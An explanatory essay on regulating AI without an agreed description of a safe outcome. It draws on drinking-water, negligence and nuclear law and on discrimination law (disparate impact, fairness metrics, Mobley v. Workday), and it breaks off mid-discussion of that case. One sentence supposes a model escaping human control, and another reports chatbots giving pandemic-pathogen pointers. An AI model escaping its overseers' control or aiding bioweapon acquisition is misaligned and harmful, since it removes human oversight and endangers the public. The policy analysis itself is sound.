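# Can regulation prevent technological catastrophe without an agreed description of the desired outcome?

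## What it means for a regulation to specify an outcome

When a public authority regulates, it orders people or firms to do or avoid something and penalises those who disobey. According to *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, regulators issue these commands to bring about a socially desirable outcome that would not occur otherwise. In that sense every regulation has an intended outcome, but the rule may not state it, and the people who wrote the rule may never have agreed on what it was.

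Regulating without an agreed description of the desired outcome often does little harm, but advanced artificial intelligence is a more awkward case. Legislators have begun to write rules against catastrophic risk from AI, and recent American laws and bills set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Yet there is no agreed description of a safe result, no agreed level of acceptable risk, and no settled way to measure either. One argument is that such regulation must therefore fail. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "specifying the outcome" means, and the phrase has at least five meanings.

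### The five elements

American drinking-water law keeps the five unusually far apart, which makes it a convenient example.

The value protected is the law's purpose, which here is the health of people who drink from public water systems. Hardly anyone disputes this value, but on its own it is too general for a waterworks engineer to comply with.

The description of the target outcome turns the value into a state of the world that one could, at least in principle, check for. Congress wrote such a description into the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, which require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a goal for each contaminant it regulates, at the level where "no known or anticipated adverse effects on the health of persons occur", with a margin of safety. The EPA explains that it bases the goal on health alone and sets it at zero for known carcinogens, such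 as arsenic, because any exposure could carry some risk of cancer. Waterworks are not legally required to meet these goals.

The next element is the measure, the quantity that somebody checks. For arsenic it is milligrams per litre of water. Some contaminants have no practical measure. Where it is not economically or technologically feasible to ascertain a contaminant's level, the U.S. Code (2017) has the EPA prescribe a treatment instead. Viruses fall under this provision, and the EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* set no limit on them at the tap. Waterworks that draw on rivers and lakes must instead remove or inactivate 99.99% of viruses by disinfecting the water and, unless they qualify for an exemption, filtering it. The agency also sets no limit on *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, but believes that treatment good enough for viruses and the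 parasite *Giardia* will control it too. In other cases the measure is a proxy for what the rule is meant to control. Coliform bacteria, for example, are not themselves a threat to health, but their presence can indicate more dangerous bacteria.

The required level is the number that separates compliance from violation. For arsenic it has been 0.010 milligrams per litre since January 2006. The gap between this limit and the goal of zero comes from feasibility and cost, not toxicology. Congress told the EPA to set the enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. If the benefits of that limit would not justify its costs, the agency may in most cases choose a weaker one. The level therefore reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, meaning the probability and size of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to permit. People who agree on the value, the goal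 and the measure can still disagree about the level.

The last element is the evidence that counts as proof. The EPA's *Drinking Water Regulatory Information* notes that the agency also sets the testing schedules and methods that water systems must follow. These details can decide whether a system complies. A system meets the coliform limit if no more than 5.0% of its samples in a month test positive, but a system that takes fewer than 40 routine samples may have only one positive. Two positives therefore break the limit for a system that takes 39 samples but not for one that takes 40. The rules on evidence also determine who must prove what. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese counts the burden of proving compliance among the features that make apparently similar rules work very differently.

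The five elements need not be in one document. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), discussing AI, points out that requirements usually become more specific from legislation to regulation to voluntary technical standards. In the water example, Congress supplied the value, the description and a method for choosing the level, and left the numbers and the sampling to the EPA. In the European Union, even voluntary standards can have legal effect, because a firm that follows a standard from an appointed standard-setting body is presumed to comply with the law. A statute without a number can therefore be enforceable if a regulator or standard-setting body can supply one.

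Under the virus rule, the EPA regulates viruses in drinking water without measuring them at the tap, and few people would call the rule empty. But the agency can do this only because it already knows which treatments remove or inactivate viruses.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Under the arsenic rule, a waterworks must achieve a result, but for viruses it must also use a prescribed kind of treatment. A design standard prescribes the technology or method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), drawing on a workshop of officials and researchers, defines a performance standard as one that fixes the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated party. Congress required performance standards for limits like the one on arsenic. The EPA must list technologies that can meet the limit but may not require a waterworks to use any of them.

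A performance standard can still leave a lot undecided. In one of the workshop's examples, a loose rule would require a railway to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule would require the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule states the desired outcome but leaves an inspector to decide on the spot what to measure and what level is acceptable. The tight rule specifies both, but three feet may be the wrong distance for a particular bend or a dry summer.

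The National Academies add a second distinction, between narrow ("micro") rules, which deal with one contributor to the eventual harm, and broad ("macro") rules, which direct the firm's attention to the harm itself. Most car-safety rules are narrow. They set separate requirements for braking, lighting and stability, although all are meant to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes. Combining the two distinctions gives a grid with four cells.

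| Position in the grid | Usual name | Example | What the regulator must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, means | Design standard | Install a particular type of valve | The hazard, a remedy that works, and how firms operate |
| Narrow, ends | Performance standard | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | How the regulated result contributes to the harm, and how to measure it |
| Broad, means | Management-based regulation | Analyse risks, write a safety plan and follow it | What a competent analysis and plan look like |
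| Broad, ends | General duty or liability | Pay for the damage from an oil spill | Which events trigger a penalty, and what the penalty should be |

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) describes cases from oil, gas and other industries. Corrosion of buried steel pipe suits a design standard because engineers understand the mechanism and can prevent it under a wide range of conditions by running a low-voltage current through the pipe. American and Canadian regulators therefore require pipeline operators to install that protection, a rule they could write only because they knew the remedy.

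A regulator setting a performance standard doesn't need to know the remedy, but does need to understand what causes the harm. The EPA limits how much mercury a power plant may emit per unit of energy. That limit makes sense because scientists have connected mercury in the environment to cancer and neurological illness, power plants are a major source of it, and instruments can measure it in the flue gas. A precise limit does little good without the causal link. The National Academies give the example of a cap on the noise of factory equipment, which would do little to prevent fires. The regulator also has to account for everything that matters. When American rules first required medicine containers that children could not open, adults struggled with them too and left the bottles open, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). For rare disasters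 such as meltdowns, regulators can't measure a plant's yearly rate directly and have to predict performance from models, which Coglianese and colleagues report makes such standards harder to implement.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and follow the plan. It assumes that the firm knows its operations better than the regulator does. The regulator needs less knowledge of the hazard but more skill in judging firms' plans.

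Regulators have to specify the least in advance when they rely on liability. Someone has to define the triggering event and the consequences, and some events, such as a large oil spill, are hard to hide. But liability still depends on a description. American employers have a general duty to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards", which does not cover a hazard that nobody has yet recognised.

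The types of regulation in the grid differ largely in who has to supply the five elements, and when. Whoever writes a tight performance standard must put the measure, the level and the evidence into the rule. If a design standard is sound, somebody has already used some measure to find out whether the remedy works, though the text need not show this. Management-based regulation leaves much of the work to the firm. Liability leaves a good part of it to a court, which has the advantage of already knowing what went wrong.

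### Before and after the harm

Design standards, performance standards and management-based rules are all before-the-fact regulation. They apply before harm occurs, so a firm can break them without hurting anybody. Liability and penalties that follow a harm are after-the-fact regulation, but they can also prevent harm, because people who expect to pay for an accident take precautions. The National Academies observe that building staff put out wet-floor signs even where no rule about signs exists.

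European law on AI uses both kinds. Its after-the-fact rules include a revised directive that extends strict producer liability, which requires no proof of fault, to software from December 2026, according to *Three Ceilings* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, leaving non-contractual claims to national law.

The technical standards for the EU's AI Act regulate before the fact, using the method of ordinary product safety. This method involves writing requirements for a fixed product, assessing the product against them, and then monitoring the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it works only if one can determine the product's relevant properties when it goes on sale. That is possible for a kettle, but often not for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

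Regulation that acts after the fact, such as liability, does not require anyone to foresee the harm, but somebody has to suffer it first. That is tolerable when the harm is a fall on a wet floor. The National Academies warn that liability may be unacceptable as the only form of control where the harm could be catastrophic.

### Frontier models

Much of the dispute over catastrophic risk concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A model at the frontier may be ordinary a year later.

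Frontier models are a type of foundation model, which users can adapt to many purposes or build into other systems. Examples include the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values, using large amounts of data, to improve a numerical score. Developers choose the data, the structure and the score, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and neither they nor a regulator can tell from the design alone what the model will do.

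Congress required in 1966 that car-safety standards use "objective terms", which in practice has meant performance standards. Coglianese and Crum point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that an AI-assisted braking system can face the same test as any other. The test need not change because the brake still has one job that everyone understands.

Foundation models can perform many different tasks, from drafting contracts to debugging software. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from AI of all kinds. In a companion paper on generative AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025) reject uniform prescriptive rules as unworkable because the models' functions vary so much. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they also doubt that performance standards would work, because the outputs that matter may be too numerous, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider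 to monitor. They favour management-based regulation instead.

Their argument concerns AI in general, but people want AI law to solve different kinds of problems. A lender's software may turn down applicants of one race more often than others. A developer may train a model on novels without paying the novelists. A model may help someone kill a great many people. Which of the five elements (the value, the description of the target outcome, the measure, the level and the evidence) already exist for bias, copyright and catastrophic risk?

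## The argument that a standard cannot be enforced without an agreed outcome

If nobody can agree on what safe advanced AI would look like, it seems to follow that nobody can regulate for it. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. To enforce a standard, somebody must be able to tell compliance from violation.
2. To tell compliance from violation, they need an agreed description of the target outcome.
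3. There is no agreed description of safe advanced AI.
4. So regulation cannot yet enforce the safety of advanced AI.

The argument depends on the word "agreed" in premise 2. If the description did not have to be agreed, a legislature could write one and enforce it over objections, just as a driver who thinks the speed limit is too low still gets a ticket for exceeding it. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why a description imposed by majority vote is not enough. The best answer is probably that when informed people disagree this much about what safety is, any description that wins the vote is likely to be wrong, and regulators would not achieve safety by enforcing a wrong description.

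### The case for each premise

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. A penalty that falls on careful and careless firms alike gives neither a reason to take care, and it lets officials punish whomever they dislike. The premise does not require perfect enforcement. Traffic police miss most speeding drivers, but they catch enough of them to make speeding less attractive. The premise also does not specify when somebody must distinguish careful firms from careless ones, so a court that can do this only after an accident still satisfies it.

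Premise 2 looks like common sense. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) ask how anyone could write a law to achieve a desirable end without knowing what that end is. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems, and the press calls all of it "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein worry that legislators will conclude that a single AI bill can deal with everything. A legislator who hasn't decided which harm to prevent can't choose a sensible remedy.

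In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people actually have. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulation can go astray in a similar way. They use the term regulatory mismatch for cases where a rule's objective does not serve the value behind it, or where the behaviour the rule produces does not serve the objective.

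One of their examples is differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data so that the results reveal little about any one person. The strength of the protection depends mainly on a number, epsilon. Roughly, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e to the power of epsilon. With epsilon at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about that person. With epsilon at 10, it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. If a law required differential privacy but did not specify epsilon, an inspector could tell which firms complied, but the public might get no privacy from any of them.

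Guha and colleagues' other main example is closer to catastrophic risk. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour to obtain the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and pointers on how to acquire them. The study helped prompt proposals to restrict large language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They also noted that restricting large open models, which anyone can download, would leave smaller and proprietary ones available, and that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Their comparison used the chatbots of 2023, so it is poor evidence about today's far more capable models. But even without that comparison, a regulator who does not know how the harm would come about could fully enforce a restriction without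 learning whether it made anybody safer.

As for premise 3, Guha and colleagues find it especially hard to say what a general-purpose model should have to achieve before a regulator licenses it. Tests before sale work best when they imitate how people will use the product, as a crash test imitates common accidents, but such a model has no particular task to imitate. Its developer also keeps changing it, so the regulator would have to decide how large an update must be before the developer needs a new licence. Guha and colleagues also find terms such as "frontier", "high risk" and "dangerous capabilities" almost limitlessly ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, warns that how to apply such terms is not obvious and depends on value judgements.

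Curl and Rozenshtein add that a model's safety depends partly on how people use it. An electric motor is safe or dangerous depending on what someone attaches it to, and a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair those flaws and the people who use them to break in.

People may also want things that no regulator can deliver together, a problem Guha and colleagues call value conflict. Restricting open models might lower the risk of a catastrophe, but open models are easier for outsiders to examine for bias. Safeguards that slow development can make it harder to win an international race. Such conflicts become more visible as proposals become more concrete, so Congress may be tempted to enact only general principles. An agency or the firms themselves would then have to settle the trade-offs, and the firms have an obvious interest in the result.

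Still, neither work supports the whole argument. Curl and Rozenshtein ask legislators to identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, which requires much less than an agreed description of a safe world. They report that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are beginning to function as a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risk. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. Guha and colleagues caution against rushing into heavy regulation, but they recommend that government collect reports of AI incidents and oversee outside audits, partly to find out what the harms are, which would be an odd place to begin if premise 2 were true.

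### Reasonable care

Courts have enforced an undefined standard for nearly two centuries. Under the law of negligence, people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the injuries that result. A judge or jury decides what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, without a statutory list of precautions. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case, a man had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. The hay did catch fire, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person.

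The nearest thing to a definition came a century later. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. The American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

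B < P × L.

Suppose a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose and would do $100,000 of damage if it did. The expected loss is $1,000, so an owner who won't spend $500 to prevent it is negligent, but one who won't spend $5,000 is not.

On an economic reading, Hand's formula describes an outcome in which the total cost of accidents and precautions is as low as possible. But courts seldom have the numbers to calculate that total, and lawyers have never agreed that minimizing it is the purpose of negligence law. Some think the purpose is to make a wrongdoer repair a wrong to a particular victim, whatever the total cost to society. People on both sides of that dispute can still agree that someone should have been on the barge.

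Negligence law arguably has an agreed outcome, that nobody is injured through carelessness, but this only restates the value the law protects. Neither a barge owner nor a court can tell from it whether an attendant may go ashore for the afternoon. The court decides that from the facts, and its decision then gives the next barge owner some guidance.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 already uses the phrase. It requires companies that develop high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to keep those systems from discriminating against consumers, although Curl and Rozenshtein noted in March 2026 that the state had delayed the Act's provisions until at least June. A legislature can easily adopt the phrase, but courts have yet to decide most of the cases that would establish what it means for AI.

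### When the content arrives

One mistake in premise 2 is the assumption that a requirement must have its full content before anyone can enforce it. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when they receive their content. A rule receives it before people act, and a standard receives it afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Regulators use "standard" for any requirement against which they judge compliance, so "open-ended standard" is a clearer name for Kaplow's kind.

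Rules typically cost more to create than open-ended standards, because the legislator has to investigate the subject first. Standards cost more to use, because people must guess how a court will judge them and the court must then work out the answer. In a simplified calculation, if writing the rule costs F more than writing the standard, and each use of the standard costs s more than each use of the rule, the rule becomes cheaper once the number of uses exceeds F ÷ s. With invented figures of $10 million for F and $50,000 for s, the break-even point is 200 uses. Speeding is common enough to justify a numerical limit, but it would be wasteful to work out in advance the answer to every variant of a dispute that comes up twice in a generation.

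By this reasoning, open-ended standards suit rare events, which would seem to include AI catastrophes. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can easily find out what that is. Under an open-ended standard, a firm may guess wrong and learn of its mistake from the judgment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the mistake does before then.

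*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) restates Kaplow's distinction between how finely a law distinguishes kinds of behaviour and when it acquires that detail. A rule can be crude, and a court can draw very fine distinctions when it interprets an open-ended standard. So even if AI safety requires a detailed account of good and bad conduct, it doesn't follow that anyone needs that account in advance.

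### Adequate protection

Negligence cases usually begin with an injury, so they are an imperfect model for catastrophic risk. American nuclear law is a harder test of premise 2, because the regulator has to decide before a plant runs whether it is safe enough.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not allow private commercial use of atomic energy, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it, and required the regulator to ensure that the use of nuclear material would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1975 its successor, the NRC, licensed reactors under that standard for about three decades before the NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986.

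The first contested licence reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1961. Labour unions objected to a permit that allowed a company to build, but not yet operate, a fast breeder reactor. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, the Court upheld the permit. The Commission had found reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk, and it could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

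Critics kept asking for a firmer standard. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court in Washington, they challenged the protection of existing reactors against a loss of cooling water. The Commission responded that it did not claim absolute assurance and that regulation was based on "reasonable assurance". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, brought the most direct challenge, over the NRC's power to order changes to plants it had already licensed. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency must ignore cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may weigh cost when considering improvements beyond that. The court added that adequate protection does not mean absolute protection.

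The Union asked for "objective criteria" to mark where adequate protection ended, fearing that without them the agency would let cost influence decisions where the law forbade it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the request in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989). The NRC had argued that a generally applicable definition did not exist and could not, "at least not yet". The court agreed that the agency could use its technical judgement to decide case by case what the phrase meant. Even the Union conceded that the concept had to evolve with knowledge and technology.

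This comes close to refuting premise 2 directly, but the NRC did not rely on the phrase "adequate protection" alone. It also had a large body of detailed licensing requirements. The NRC explained that the first question about a proposed change, and very often the only one, was whether the plant complied with those requirements and with its operator's written commitments. If it did, the agency presumed that protection was adequate, unless something such as new information overcame the presumption. An inspector could therefore check specific requirements without ever having to define adequate protection. The undefined phrase mattered most when somebody discovered that the specific requirements were not enough.

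A regulator can enforce an enforceable standard badly. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the agency's rule on changes to existing plants had not forced it to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Others complained that the staff had ordered changes that cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants less safe. The D.C. Circuit observed in 1987 that all the commentators seemed to agree that the rule had failed to make the process systematic or rational. Clearer criteria might have helped with both complaints, so the Union's argument had some merit even though it lost.

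Definitions can also come from decisions. Some sixty years after Congress enacted the phrase "adequate protection", Jamali (2015) proposed, in a *Nuclear News* article about the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites, that the department base its own definition of the phrase on the NRC's precedents. This reverses the order in premise 2, which puts the description before the decisions.

Nuclear regulators did have advantages. They knew the main ways a reactor could release radiation, and the Commission once called the loss-of-coolant accident perhaps the most-studied hypothetical accident in history. Regulators could also refuse a licence, and they learned something about how reactors behaved from every application, inspection and malfunction, not only from disasters.

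### Agreement without shared reasons

Nuclear regulators and their critics could disagree about what adequate protection meant and still agree that a particular plant needed a particular repair. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that judges, and people in general, often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory that justifies it. For example, people can agree to protect endangered species even if some think humans owe something to nature, others value stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine.

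Sunstein also described agreements in which people accept a general phrase but disagree about what it requires. "Adequate protection" is an example. Congress could enact it because members with different views of nuclear risk could all vote for it, and regulators then had to decide what it required when they licensed plants.

Sunstein's idea bears mainly on premise 2. It removes the need for an agreed description of the outcome if people can agree on enough particular decisions. Some agreement of this kind may be possible in AI. One person fears that terrorists will misuse a model, another that the model will escape human control, and a third only that a competitor will copy it. All three can support requiring developers to protect a model's weights (the values set during training) from theft.

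However, agreement on a decision isn't evidence that it works. Three people with different reasons can all be wrong about whether a lock will keep a thief out. In ordinary law, they may discover their mistake after the next burglary. Sunstein's account helps to explain how a divided society can make decisions, but it is less helpful for finding out whether those decisions were good.

### Problems with no definitive formulation

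Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) may be the best support for premise 3. It contrasts the "tame" problems of science and engineering with the "wicked" problems of public policy. Everyone knows what counts as a solution to a chess problem, but not to poverty or crime. A person who thinks that poverty comes from low wages will describe a different problem from one who thinks that it comes from poor schooling, and each description suggests its own remedy. So one cannot first define the problem and then solve it, which is what Rittel and Webber meant by saying that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation.

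Much of the dispute over advanced AI resembles this. Someone who sees the danger as misuse wants control over who can use a model. Someone who sees it as a flaw in training wants different training, and someone who sees it as a race between companies wants to slow the race. If Rittel and Webber are right about problems of this sort, the missing description in premise 3 may not be a gap that more research will fill. The "yet" in the conclusion would then be too hopeful. (Agreement on avoiding a disaster may be easier to reach than agreement on what a good future with AI would be, so premise 3 may be true of one and false of the other.)

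The same paper weakens premise 2. Its examples of problems with no definitive formulation include crime, school curricula and the routes of motorways, yet governments legislate about all of these.

But Rittel and Webber also argue that wicked problems have no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution, because its consequences keep spreading. Every attempt has lasting effects, since a planner cannot build a motorway, see how it works and then remove all trace of it. They concluded that planners have little opportunity to learn by trial and error. Courts and licensing agencies depend on that kind of learning when they work with undefined terms.

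### What is left of the argument

The examples of reasonable care and adequate protection show that premise 2 is false as stated. In both, the law lacked an agreed outcome but had something else to rely on. A regulator with neither would have serious difficulty enforcing a standard. A more defensible premise is that telling compliance from violation requires either an agreed description of the target outcome, or a trusted way to decide cases and enough cases to learn from.

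An institution is trusted, and not just popular, only if the people who decide can get the facts, understand them and rule against a powerful firm, and the losing side generally accepts the ruling. A court that can't examine a model, or an agency that relies on the developer's staff to explain the results, may satisfy few of these conditions. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

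Whether there are "enough cases" depends partly on their number, but the regulator must also be able to learn from them which decisions were mistaken. A regulator that approves a hundred models and never finds out which approvals were unwise may become more consistent without making better decisions. Near misses and malfunctions can reveal these mistakes, so the incident reports that Guha and colleagues recommend could be useful even under a law with no settled description of safety.

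So law can work without an agreed outcome if it has a trusted way to decide cases and enough cases to learn from. How easily AI regulation can meet these conditions depends on the harm. A lender's software may turn down thousands of applicants in a year, and each refusal leaves a record that a court can examine.

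## Bias: a shared value, existing law and disputed measures

American law already bans much of the discrimination that people fear from software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress later passed laws against discrimination based on disability and, for workers aged 40 and over, age. It also passed similar laws for credit and housing. These laws can apply to decisions made with AI without mentioning it. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks Title VII whether a manager or a program sorted the applications.

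One body of law can cover so many tools because they do much the same job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts predictive systems, which developers build for a single task, with generative ones, which have no particular task. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers or tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness. Evaluators can also test them on past cases with known outcomes that the developer kept out of the training data. For example, a lender can run a credit model on old loans and compare its error rates for men and women. Wang and colleagues find no shared regulatory objective of this kind for generative systems.

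### Treatment and impact

Discrimination law covers both intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, and disparate impact, an unequal effect that the employer cannot justify.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these employment laws, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over alleged disparate treatment by software. The agency accused the company of programming its system to reject women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. An applicant had noticed the problem after applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

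Most employers leave less evidence than that, so courts ask each side in turn to produce some. Under the Supreme Court's scheme in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), applicants first show that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected while the employer kept looking for candidates. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, such as a lack of experience, but does not have to prove it. An applicant who proves the reason is a pretext may still win. The burden of persuading the court of intentional discrimination stays with the applicant throughout.

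Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted who would do the work well. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding any intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, with its own sequence of burdens. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove, and not merely assert, that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. (In age cases the employer's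 defence is easier, since it need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

Disparate impact suits software well, because a program has no motive for a court to examine. Removing race and age from the data does not rule out a disparate impact. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, points out that an application also gives a person's address, schools and past employers, which allow fairly good guesses about race, age and sex.

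The two doctrines can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results for that reason was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The description of the target outcome is therefore less settled than the value behind it. Nearly everyone agrees that race should not decide who gets promoted, but they may disagree about whether New Haven's exam or its cancellation was the violation.

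### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for when a difference in selection rates is large enough to cause concern. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose an employer selects 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 12 of 40 from another. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.5, well below 0.8. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap is about three times the typical random variation between groups of that size.

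But the rule is only a screening guide. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 may be able to show that the selection method is necessary for the job, and an employer above 0.8 may still lose a discrimination case. The guidelines also allow for sample size. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would have reversed the result. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but such a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance.

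The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an approval ratio of 0.92 and passes easily, although it refuses the second group five times as often (10% against 2%).

### Measures that cannot all be equal

A more careful measure would consider whether the decisions were correct. This leads to a problem that better software can reduce but usually cannot remove.

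Suppose a lender uses a program to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. Four quantities describe how the program performs for a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the program fails to flag.
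- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom the program flags anyway.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), pointed out that these quantities are tied together:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting applicants. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of all applicants. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who would have repaid, gives the false positive rate.

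Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups, and that half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B would. The results for 1,000 applicants from each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
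| Approved | 50% | 80% |

Flagged applicants default at the same rate in both groups, and the program misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet reliable borrowers in group A are four times as likely to be denied a loan as those in the other group. The program also fails the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the approval rates is 0.625, below 0.8.

The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. If the program still caught 400 defaulters, it would wrongly flag only 25 people, so its PPV for group A would rise to 94% and no longer match group B's. The lender could instead flag fewer people in group A, but it would then miss more defaulters. Some inequality remains unless the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair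 Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The developer replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Neither side defended racial bias, and both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

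The base rate may be in doubt. Lenders learn who repays only from the people they lent to, and police records show arrests rather than crimes. If past discrimination affected the records, a program's predictions can match them perfectly and still be unfair.

American discrimination law does not prescribe one of these measures for every case. A disparate impact case usually starts from selection rates, but the parties can argue about accuracy and mistakes when they dispute business necessity. "Business necessity" is an open-ended standard in Kaplow's sense, so courts supply much of its content when they decide cases.

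### The case against Workday

The leading American test is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. One disputed tool compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

Workday wasn't the employer in any of those cases, so the court first had to decide whether it could be liable. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that it could, if employers had in effect delegated part of their hiring to its software. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a University of Miami law review article, she dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate impact claim proceed.

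The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, then allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the case. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Judge Lin reasoned that common evidence could address these points for all the applicants, even though they had different qualifications and applied to different employers. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

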